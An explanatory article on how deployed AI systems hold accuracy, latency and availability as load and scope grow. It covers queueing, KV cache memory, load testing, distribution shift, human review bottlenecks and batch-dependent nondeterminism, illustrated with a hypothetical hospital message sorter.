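# How AI systems hold their performance under heavier workload and wider use

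## What it means for a deployed model to keep performing well

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the name of a plant or a question into a written answer. Developers choose the function's general form, and a computer then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. A small predictive model may have a few dozen weights and produce one category or number, while a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, has billions and produces text. A model is deployed once an organisation uses it on real cases. People then use it as part of a system, which also includes the computers that run the model and the software that carries inputs in and outputs out. Each input that someone sends for an answer is called a request.

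The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) define test data in their AI terminology standard 22989, *Information technology* (2022), as the cases used to assess a finished model. These cases must not overlap with the training data. Evaluators score the model's outputs against labels, which are the answers somebody recorded as correct. ISO/IEC notes that a label may not match the real-world value. If two nurses would disagree about whether a message is urgent, a model's accuracy is how often it agrees with the nurse who wrote the labels.

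A deployed model can perform worse even if its weights stay the same. This can happen when it receives more requests, people use it for untested tasks, or the world no longer matches its training data. Sustainment means keeping the system accurate, useful and affordable as these conditions change. The US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework for AI pairs sustainment with expanded use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a separate report on monitoring, AI 800-4.

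### A hospital that sorts messages

A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 messages a day from patients through its website, and a model sends each one to a desk: urgent care, prescriptions, appointments or billing. Nine in ten are routine, such as requests for repeat prescriptions. The rest are unusual, perhaps because the patient describes several problems at once.

| Kind of message | Messages a day | Accuracy | Sorted correctly | Sorted wrongly |
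|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Unusual | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 92.5% | 925 | 75 |

Unusual messages are a tenth of the total and account for two fifths of the errors.

The hospital now wants to extend the system to 10,000 messages a day and to clinics that have never used it. A message would arrive about every 9 seconds on average, instead of every 86. Even if accuracy held at 92.5%, the number of misdirected messages would rise from 75 a day to 750, and the staff who catch and redirect them would have ten times the work.

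### Why a test score holds only for its test

The 92.5% figure is a weighted average, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70%. The weights are the shares of routine and unusual messages from the patients who happened to write to this hospital. If *u* is the share of unusual messages, overall accuracy is 95% − 25% × *u*, so every additional ten percentage points of unusual messages lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. This holds only if the new clinics' routine messages are as easy as the old ones and their unusual messages are no harder.

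A model's test score also depends on which questions happened to be included. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the agency's publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions from which the test questions came. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Using results from 22 large language models on three benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

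Suppose the hospital's percentages came from one test of 1,000 messages drawn at random from its own traffic. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For overall accuracy, this is about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 91% to 94%. For the 100 unusual messages, the interval is 61% to 79%. So the hospital has a fairly precise estimate of its overall accuracy but a poor one of its accuracy on unusual messages, which may be the kind the new clinics send.

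Neither interval applies to the clinics. Generalized accuracy extends a score to further questions like those in the test, and no formula can establish that another clinic's messages are like them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, therefore advises evaluators to publish an accuracy figure with a description of the test set, which should represent the conditions of expected use. It also suggests reporting results separately for different segments of the data, as in the hospital's table.

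### Load, scope and time

Performance, then, is not a fixed property of a model. One can write it as a function of three things that change while the weights stay the same:

performance = *f*(load, scope, time)

Load is the number of requests that the system must serve per unit of time. Scope is the set of tasks, users and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. Wider use may fall inside or outside that scope. Time matters because patients, illnesses and hospital procedures change even when load and scope do not. The work can also grow at constant load if each request requires more processing, for example when the system must read a patient's whole correspondence instead of one message.

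The hospital's plan changes load and scope together, and because the rollout lasts months, changes over time could also affect performance. If accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88% by the end, the drop alone would not identify the cause. The hospital could learn more by changing one factor at a time. It might first send the system a few hundred messages a day from the new clinics, well within the old load, and separately replay ten times the usual volume of its own past messages on a copy of the system. This takes longer and will not catch problems that appear only when high load and unfamiliar messages coincide.

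### Service and answer quality

"Performance" has two meanings here that should have separate names, because people from different fields tend to assume their own. In software engineering, the word typically means how fast and efficiently a program runs, while in AI it means how well a system does its task. This explanation comes from the final draft of the ISO/IEC quality standard for AI systems, as reproduced by arc42, an online reference on software quality.

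*Service* covers latency and availability. Latency is the time from sending a request to receiving the answer, or its first part. Availability is whether the system is there to use when somebody needs it. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives the usual formula:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to recovery. A system with an MTTF of 720 hours and an MTTR of two hours has an availability of 720/722, or 99.7%, which means it is down for about a day a year.

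*Answer quality* covers accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Many models also attach a confidence level to each answer, and calibration is how closely those levels match the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. A model can sort 92.5% of messages correctly and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it attaches 99% confidence to every answer. Staff who check only low-confidence messages will catch none of that model's errors.

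Service can fail while answer quality holds. Suppose a Monday morning backlog delays a message about chest pain, and it reaches urgent care forty minutes late. The model chose the right desk, so the day's accuracy would still be 92.5%. Answer quality can also fall without affecting latency or availability. If the hospital moves its diabetes patients from the general prescriptions desk to a specialist nurse and nobody updates the model, it will keep sending their messages to the old desk within a second. An engineer who monitors only the servers would see no sign of a problem.

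### Robustness, reliability and scalability

Three words recur in contracts and policies about deployed AI. The standards bodies define all of them, though not always in the same way.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines **robustness** as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under *any* circumstances. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general information technology vocabulary published the same month, adopts this definition but changes "any" to "a variety of". NIST uses the softer wording in its framework, which it is now revising. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2023), the quality standard for AI systems numbered 25059, returns to "any circumstances" but replaces "level of performance" with "functional correctness", which means correct results with the needed degree of precision. A draft second edition, which the European standards committee circulated as CEN's *Software engineering*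 (2025), keeps that definition. The vote on the draft closed in March 2026.

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as a *degree*, so it is more sensible to read "any circumstances" as the range over which to look for failures than as a pass mark. Every model would fail such a pass mark, and the standard itself notes that machine-learning systems do not usually give correct results in all the circumstances people observe. The switch to functional correctness also matters in practice. On that Monday morning, the hospital's system gave correct answers late, so it kept its functional correctness. Whether it kept its "level of performance" depends on what the reader takes "performance" to mean.

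NIST goes further than the others by extending robustness to unanticipated uses and adding that a system in an unexpected setting should behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. A message sorter that passed every unfamiliar message to a nurse would do well by that standard, even though it left those messages unsorted.

**Reliability.** The ISO/IEC general vocabulary gives two definitions. A system is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The cybersecurity definition requires consistent intended behaviour and results, but specifies no interval or conditions. The difference matters in contracts. Suppose a supplier promises a hospital that its system will sort every message within one minute, for a year, at up to 1,000 messages a day. This promise fits the first definition, and it no longer applies when the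 load reaches 10,000 messages a day, because ISO/IEC counts stress levels among the conditions. A promise of consistent behaviour has no such limit, but it gives the hospital little that it could test. NIST uses the definition with an interval and allows the interval to be the system's entire lifetime.

Sources disagree on how robustness and reliability relate. ISO/IEC 25059 treats robustness as a part of reliability. The TAID Working Group likewise proposes to measure reliability partly by robustness to inputs that an adversary has altered, alongside calibration and accuracy on data similar to the training data. *Robustness*, an undated encyclopaedia entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues, separates the two, using robustness for harsh or abnormal conditions and reliability for failures in normal operation, including wear and obsolescence. Under that distinction,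 a drop in accuracy at a new clinic could be a problem of either kind, depending on whether a new clinic is considered normal. A requirement can avoid this ambiguity by specifying the clinic, the load, the period and the lowest acceptable accuracy.

**Scalability** is a term from general software engineering. The latest revision of ISO/IEC's product quality standard 25010, *Systems and software engineering* (2023), added it as a part of flexibility. *Flexibility*, a guide page to these standards, describes it as the degree to which a product can "handle growing or shrinking workloads" or adapt its capacity to them. The standard lists capacity separately, as meeting a requirement for a maximum, such as the number of simultaneous users. A system that can handle a required maximum of 10,000 messages a day has enough capacity, and one that can add and release computers as the volume changes is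 scalable. Correct answers come under a different heading, so a supplier could truthfully call the hospital's system scalable even if it misdirected half the messages from the new clinics.

### Three ways the data can change

Changes in scope and changes over time both affect a model by changing its input data. Detecting these changes requires comparing new inputs with reference data, which may be the training data, the test data or data from an early period of use. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift, and a shift that develops over time is called drift.

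Let *x* stand for an input and *y* for its right answer. P(*x*) is how often each input occurs, and P(*y* | *x*), read "the probability of *y* given *x*", is how likely each answer is to be right for that input. How often an input and an answer occur together can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* | *y*)

The three standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

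In **covariate shift**, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. A phone app learns to name trees from summer photographs, and in January its users send pictures of bare branches. An oak without leaves is still an oak, so what the model learned remains true, but it was trained on few such pictures, if any, and may do badly on them.

In **label shift**, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Flu is rarer in summer than in January, though it causes the same symptoms in both. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 5% of all patients have flu, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. If 30% have flu, the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. A model trained on summer patients will miss many cases in January.

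In **concept shift**, P(*y* | *x*) changes because the link between input and answer has changed. Suppose a model predicts whether a flat will sell for more than £300,000. If prices rise by a third, the right answer for a flat can change from no to yes even though its description is the same. The definition needs the word "because" to exclude cases like the flu example, where P(*y* | *x*) also changed, from 30% to 77%, but the new frequency of flu explains the whole change.

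All three kinds of shift could reach the hospital at once. The new clinics may have older patients who write longer messages (covariate shift), and a winter outbreak may raise the share of messages that belong with urgent care (label shift). One clinic may also have its own wound nurse, who should get some messages that would go to urgent care at the main hospital. If the model sees only the text, this is concept shift from the first day. The hospital can detect the longer messages by comparing new text with old, but not the difference in routing, because the wound messages look the same as before. It will learn of that problem only when someone at the clinic mentions it or checks where the messages should have gone.

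## What happens to speed and availability as requests increase

Requests arrive at irregular intervals, so a queue can form even when a server is fast enough for the average load. If two requests arrive at the same moment, one has to wait. The server may later sit idle, but it cannot use that time to process requests that haven't been sent yet. As the load rises, the server has less idle time, so queues take longer to clear.

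### Why delay rises slowly and then sharply

The simplest mathematical model of this process, which queueing theorists call the M/M/1 queue, has one server that handles one request at a time. If requests arrive at an average rate of λ per second and the server can complete μ per second, the mean time from arrival to answer is

mean time = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a server that can complete 10 requests a second, this gives:

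| Arrivals per second | Share of time the server is busy | Mean time to an answer | Mean number of requests waiting or in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 s | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 s | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 s | 9 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 s | 99 |

The mean delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ, where μ is the number of requests the server can process per second and λ is the number that arrive. It doubles each time the spare capacity halves. If the server can process 10 requests a second, raising arrivals from 5 to 9 a second adds 0.8 seconds to the mean delay, and raising them from 9 to 9.9 adds another 9 seconds. If the server handles requests in order of arrival, about one in twenty takes more than three times the mean delay.

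The formula holds only if requests arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate below μ, and nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes the work per request follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones. Wider variation makes waits longer, because one very long request holds up everything behind it. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (Mitzenmacher and Shahout, 2025) reports that at 95% load, the mean time is 20 times the average service time under the exponential assumption, and 58 times under a distribution with more very long requests.

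The steady rate matters most for the hospital. Suppose its language model takes five seconds to sort each message, so the server can sort 720 an hour. After the expansion, 10,000 messages a day would average 417 an hour, or 58% of capacity, and the formula gives a mean time of 12 seconds. But patients write more on Monday mornings. If 880 messages an hour arrive between 8 and 11 a.m., the backlog grows by 160 an hour and reaches 480. A message about chest pain that arrives at 11 then waits 40 minutes, even though the average load for the day is well below capacity.

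### How a language model server works through its requests

Most language model servers do not handle one request at a time, and the time each request takes depends on how many others the server is handling. The models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. They usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Mitzenmacher and Shahout divide the time for a request into three parts:

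response time = waiting time + time to read the prompt + (number of output tokens × time per output token)

A request first waits until the server has room for it. In the prefill phase, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the speed depends mainly on how fast the chip calculates. In the decode phase, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to load the model's weights from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the calculation itself. To avoid repeating this for each user, the server batches many requests, loads the weights once and produces the next token for all of them.

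With continuous batching, a server removes finished requests from the batch and adds waiting ones after every pass, so a user who needs a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish. A long prompt that joins the batch can still delay everyone's next token, so many servers split long prompts into chunks and process one chunk per pass.

Batching makes each user's answer slower but lets the chip do more work in total. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. With five simulated users, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote about 70 tokens a second for each user. With 200 users, it wrote about 22. If all 200 were receiving text at once, the chip was producing about twelve times as many tokens a second as with five. Which requests share a batch can also change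 the answers slightly, as discussed in the next section.

### How memory limits the number of simultaneous requests

The model uses all the earlier tokens to write each new one. Repeating the calculations for those tokens every time would be slow, so the server stores two sets of numbers for each token, known as keys and values, at every layer of the model. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and the server normally keeps it in GPU memory until the answer is complete.

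Its size follows from the model's design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of its model family, lists 80 layers for the 70-billion-weight version. Each layer has eight key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each head has 128 numbers per key or value. At two bytes per number, Denneman (2026), in *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory*, calculates for Llama-3.1-70B:

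2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

The KV cache of a model with 70 billion parameters can take up about 0.33 MB per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives an equivalent figure of 41.9 GB for 128,000 tokens. At that rate, a request with 8,192 tokens of prompt and answer needs 2.7 GB. Four chips with 80 GB each have 320 GB of memory, of which the model's weights take up 140 GB (70 billion × 2 bytes). The remaining 180 GB can hold at most 67 such requests, so the next one must wait, even if the chips could calculate faster.

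In practice the limit is lower. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey, notes that the same memory must also hold temporary results and buffers, along with some slack from how software allocates space. By default, the widely used serving program vLLM keeps a tenth of GPU memory free. Here, that would leave 148 GB for the cache, enough for 55 requests.

Shorter requests need less cache space, so the limit is on total tokens rather than requests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured the cache space that vLLM set aside for Qwen3-14B on one 80 GB chip at 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens or 7 of 32,768. Counting requests can therefore miss a large rise in work. In an example from Munaf's *Observability for LLMs* (2026), the request rate stayed the same while prompts grew, and the server completed less and users waited longer.

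Newer designs need much less memory per token. Raschka's *KV cache calculations* gives 68.6 KiB for DeepSeek V3 and about 9.6 KiB for the growing part of the cache in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Llama-3.1-70B needs 320 KiB. An operator who changes models should repeat the calculation before buying more chips.

### From memory to requests per second

A limit of 67 simultaneous requests does not tell the hospital how many messages it can sort in an hour, because that also depends on how long each one occupies the memory. Nie, Si and Zhou (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference*, combine the two. They add up the tokens that a request holds in memory during each pass, from the first chunk of its prompt to the last token of its answer. If *G* is the average of this sum over all requests, *M* the number of tokens that fit in memory and *b* the time per pass, then

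service rate = *M* / (*b* × *G*)

They tested the formula with Llama-3-8B on one GPU that had room for 131,000 tokens and took 0.0372 seconds per pass. Prompts and answers ranged from 10 to 1,600 tokens, which makes *G* about 1.08 million. The predicted rate is 131,000 / (0.0372 × 1.08 million), or about 3.26 requests a second, and the measured rate was 3.39. The error stayed below 10% in their other workloads, including one with long documents, where the same kind of GPU completed 0.61 requests a second.

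At one and three requests a second, the queue in this test usually held no more than five requests. At five a second, it grew throughout the test. Requests were arriving 1.6 a second faster than the system could process them, which would add nearly 100 to the queue every minute.

The result also gives the number of GPUs to buy. An operator who expects 20 such requests a second and wants the chips to run at 90% of capacity needs 20 / (3.26 × 0.9) = 6.8 GPUs, which rounds up to seven. That is enough to keep the queue from growing without limit, but delays may still be long, depending on bursts of requests and how much spare capacity remains.

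Nie and colleagues assume that the server rarely has to move cached data out of a full GPU and can do so without delay. These assumptions are reasonable at moderate load but risky near the limit. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that memory can overflow later because requests keep growing after the server admits them. The server then has to interrupt some requests and either copy their cached data elsewhere, which takes time, or delete the data and repeat the work. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) notes that memory pressure can reduce the service rate in this way, an effect that standard queueing models leave out. In the formula at the start of this section, λ rises while μ falls, so delay grows faster than the table suggests.

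### Goodput

Throughput is the number of requests a server completes per second, including those it completes too late to be useful. Goodput is the number it completes per second within the promised latency, so goodput can fall while throughput stays the same.

*LoomKV* (2026) shows that admitting more requests at once can reduce the number served quickly enough. Its measure of goodput counts only requests whose first token arrives within two seconds and whose later tokens arrive no more than 40 milliseconds apart. In one experiment with 64 active sessions, the researchers raised the limit on requests admitted at once from 12 to 16. The average number in progress rose by only 0.8, because GPU memory was already nearly full, while the number waiting rose by 2.9. Goodput fell from 10.6 requests a minute to 3.7. An operator who raised such a limit to serve more people, and tracked only admitted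 requests, could wrongly conclude that the change had worked.

### Retries and defences against overload

A server can stay overloaded after the cause has passed. For example, if a server that can complete 10 requests a second receives 9 a second and stops for one minute, 540 requests will be waiting when it restarts. New requests keep arriving, so the backlog shrinks by only one request a second and takes nine minutes to clear.

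Now suppose users' software gives up after 30 seconds and sends the request again, while the original stays in the queue. Every request that waits longer than 30 seconds produces at least one copy, so arrivals rise from 9 a second to 18 or more, and the queue never clears. An hour after a one-minute fault, the server completes 10 requests a second, its maximum throughput, but goodput is close to zero because hardly anyone is still waiting for the answers.

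*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes a milder case at Microsoft. Long requests timed out in the user-facing part of the system, although the model servers later completed them. Engineers began sending answers in pieces as the model wrote them, which kept the connections active. For one customer, the share of requests timing out fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The usual precautions against retry overload are to limit the number of retries, wait longer before each one and randomize the waits so that users' software does not retry all at once. The server can also discard requests whose senders have given up.

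**Refusing some requests** shortens the wait for the rest. If 12 requests a second reach the server that can handle ten, the queue grows by two a second, and after ten minutes every new request waits two minutes. If the server immediately refuses a quarter of them at random, it accepts nine a second and answers them in one second on average. Microsoft's engineers limited how many requests and tokens could be pending and slowed down individual customers who sent too many. A hospital cannot turn away a patient's message, but its software can pass the message to a clerk who sorts it by hand.

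**Priorities** change who waits without adding capacity. One option is to serve short requests first. Mitzenmacher and Shahout report that at 90% load, always working on the job with the least work left reduces the mean time from 10 service times to 3.6. With rough predictions of job length, the mean time falls to about 5. The gain is smaller for a language model, because interrupting a request means storing, moving or rebuilding its cache. Long requests may also wait longer. The hospital would rather serve urgent messages first, but it does not know which are urgent until the model has sorted them, so it would need a cruder signal, such as a box patients can tick on the form.

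**Adding servers** increases capacity, but not immediately, because the operator needs free GPUs and each new server must load the model before it can answer requests. This works well for the hospital's Monday peak, which the hospital can predict and prepare for at half past seven, but poorly for a sudden surge unless the operator pays for idle machines.

**Fallback models** are smaller models that take over when the main one is overloaded. They are faster but may be less accurate, so heavy load may lower the quality of answers instead of delaying them. A hospital that plans to use one needs to test it beforehand on the hospital's own messages, and to record which model sorted each message.

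### What fails in practice

Ranganathan and colleagues also counted the causes of all 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a large Microsoft service for language models and other AI models, assigning one cause to each incident.

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Common examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model | 94 | 60% | Timeouts, exhausted memory or computing capacity, crashes |
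| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | Wrong deployment settings, faulty machines |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | Missing or wrong information in request headers |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | Problems during updates, badly set alerts |

Timeouts made up about 40% of the engine failures and exhausted resources another 29%. Together they account for roughly 42% of all the incidents. High load did not necessarily cause all of these, since a long request can time out on a quiet server. Some of the infrastructure failures also involved a shortage of computing capacity. When an incident had several causes, the reviewers chose the one that came first in its summary, which tends to hide combinations such as a faulty machine on a busy day. When they relabelled a sample of incidents, the new labels matched the first ones about 90% of the time, so the categories are at least consistent. The data come from one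 company's service, however, and less severe incidents may have different causes.

Monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before customers reported them. In nearly half of all cases, engineers only watched until the problem passed. They changed code or settings in 28% and added capacity in 10%. In May, a quarter of the incidents took more than about 49 hours to resolve. The affected service was not necessarily down all that time, but recovery time has a large effect on availability. In the earlier example, increasing recovery time from two hours to 49 would lower availability from 99.7% to 93.6%.

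### How load tests mislead

An operator can look for these limits in advance by sending artificial traffic to a copy of the system. The result depends heavily on how the test sends its requests.

Many tests use a fixed number of simulated users, each of whom waits for an answer before sending the next request. When the server slows down, these users send requests less often, so the test can miss an overload. If 50 such users test the ten-per-second server, it never has more than 50 requests at once, and the average response takes five seconds however long the test runs. Real patients send requests without waiting for one another's answers. If they send 12 requests a second, after an hour the queue holds 7,200 and a new request waits 12 minutes.

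Olympio and colleagues ran this kind of test and measured a median time to the first token of 91 milliseconds with 200 users, about 12 seconds with 500 and 18.5 seconds with 1,000. The server therefore reached its limit somewhere between 200 and 500 users. Doubling the number of users from 500 to 1,000 increased the delay by only about half, because each user sent fewer requests. The researchers warn against using their figures to predict how a system will behave with real traffic. They designed the test to compare versions of a system under identical conditions. It works well for that purpose, since the average variation between repeated runs fell from 15.2% under their loosest procedure to 2.2% under their strictest.

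Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, agree that testing with a fixed number of simultaneous requests hides overload. They also found an error that makes the server look slower than it is. Many testing programs use a single process to send requests and record the tokens that come back. If tokens arrive faster than the process can record them, they wait on the test computer, and the program counts this wait as a delay at the server.

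To measure the effect, Chandrasekar and Kramberger connected several programs to a simulated server that answered almost instantly, so any delay had to come from the test itself. They set each program to send 1,000 requests a second. One single-process program reached 146 and another 443, and single-process programs reported false delays of up to 58 seconds. The researchers' own program, which divides the work among many processes, reached 1,000 with a false delay of 0.63 milliseconds. They had a stake in that result, but anyone can check their basic point by comparing a test's intended request rate with the rate it achieved.

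Tests can also fail because the load is too high. Engineers at the software company Red Hat ran 4,506 tests of different models and chips in 2025 and had to reject more than half because requests arrived faster than the server could process them. When that happens, the queue keeps growing. If 12 requests arrive each second at the server that can process ten, the delay is 12 seconds after one minute and 120 seconds after ten minutes. The measured delay therefore depends mostly on how long the test ran. It shows that the load is too high but is of little use for comparing two systems.

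A more reliable test sends requests at set times, whether or not earlier answers have arrived, and raises the rate in steps. It uses prompts and answers of realistic length and reports goodput at each step. The hospital's results also depend on how it replays its old messages at ten times the volume. If it plays back one Monday ten times faster, the three-hour peak lasts only 18 minutes, the backlog reaches 48 messages and the longest wait is four minutes. If it combines the messages from ten past Mondays and sends each at its original time of day, the peak lasts three hours and the test shows the 40-minute wait.

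### When people are the bottleneck

Many AI systems pass uncertain cases to people, and these cases wait in a queue until someone can check them. Suppose the hospital's model flags one message in twenty for checking, and two staff members can together check 60 a day. At 1,000 messages a day, they receive 50 and keep up. At 10,000 a day, they receive 500, and the backlog grows by 440 a day. After five days, there are 2,200 unchecked messages, which would take the two of them more than five weeks to clear, even if no more arrived and they took no days off.

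To keep up, the hospital would need at least 17 people working at the same pace, and about 20 to keep the slack it has now. It could instead have the model flag fewer messages, but staying within 60 a day would mean flagging 0.6% of them instead of 5%. Most of the messages that staff now check would then go straight to a desk. Adding servers for the model may be easy, but the hospital has to hire and train each new reviewer. If the new clinics send more unusual messages, the flagged share may also rise, and then 20 people would not be enough.

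The demand for human help can rise suddenly when one event makes many cases uncertain at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did for driverless taxis on 20 December 2025. Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for a reply, which added to the congestion.

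In a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that the first traffic lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and replies took longer. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops resulted from ordinary traffic or other drivers rather than dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The filing gave no figures for the requests or the reply times, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded the workers' capacity.

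Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that two months later, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work well when cars request help at different times and for unrelated reasons. A power cut removes this independence, which the simple queueing formula also assumes.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller and was now adapting them to its current scale. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a district as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how often a remote worker's reply used to stop a car from making a mistake.

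## How load can change the answers themselves

Load can change an answer as well as delay it. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies. A busier server adds up the model's numbers in a different order, which can change how they round. The software that spreads requests across servers can send more of them to a faulty one. Operators can also save time or money in ways that lower quality.

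### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, the first step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. The same thing happens at the next two steps, so the total is 100. If the chip adds the numbers in pairs instead, the result is different:

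100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100

0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8

100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101

The exact sum is 101.2. Both methods follow the rules of arithmetic, but they round at different points.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sum of four numbers to explain how load affects the order of addition. If a batch holds only one request, the software splits the request's sum between two of the GPU's processors to keep both busy, then combines the halves. If the batch holds four requests, each processor gets whole sums and adds each one from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would produce 101 on a quiet server and 100 on a busier one.

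In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab found that answers vary mainly because batch size changes with how many other people are using the server. Standard serving software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests share its batch. The lab also presented evidence against a common explanation, that answers vary because a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

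A tiny rounding difference rarely changes the text. For each new token, the model gives every candidate a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With two candidates, the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its score minus the other's. Suppose rounding raises *d* by 0.05. If *d* was 5, the probability moves from 99.33% to 99.36%, and the first candidate stays ahead. If *d* was −0.02, the probability moves from 49.5% to 50.7%, and the first candidate overtakes the second.

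*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these fluctuations in several models on four types of chip. They were small for probabilities near 0 or 1 and much larger between 0.1 and 0.9. They also grew as the batch size rose from 2 to 16. Long answers are more likely to be affected because they contain more tokens that could change.

Once one token changes, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 350 requests one at a time, and then again in batches at six requests a second. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but they diverged quickly after the first difference.

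Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. It set the temperature to zero so that the model would always choose the most probable token. The model still gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard code with batch-invariant code, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 answers were the same.

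### Whether different answers are worse

Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so the number of different answers is a poor measure of accuracy. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy directly. They gave two models the 1,319 school-level maths problems in the GSM8K benchmark at three loads, using standard serving software, with no random choice between tokens.

| Load | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
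|---|---|---|
| 8 problems at once | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| 64 at once | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| All 1,319 at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |
| Problems whose text changed between loads | 790 | 484 |
| Problems whose final answer changed | 33 | 16 |

Load changed the Qwen model's final answer on 33 problems, but the number of correct answers varied only between 1,236 and 1,240. Most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. The Qwen model scored highest at the heaviest load and the Llama model scored lowest there, so there is no sign that load steadily reduces accuracy. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than any of these differences.

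This is expected if rounding mainly affects near-ties. Rounding does not tend to favour wrong answers, and the problems it affects are those on which the model was almost undecided. The result may not hold for tasks that need much longer answers, where a model has more chances to make a mistake and not recover from it.

*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) compares batch size with other changes that should not affect a test score. It measures variation in the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. Accuracy varied by 0.61% across batch sizes from 1 to 128, which would be about 0.4 percentage points if average accuracy were 70%. It varied by 0.52% across number formats and 0.48% across GPU models. Shuffling the answer options had a larger effect (0.75%), as did changing the date that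 chat software inserts into the model's instructions (0.78%). Batch size is therefore one of several small disturbances, at least for this model and test.

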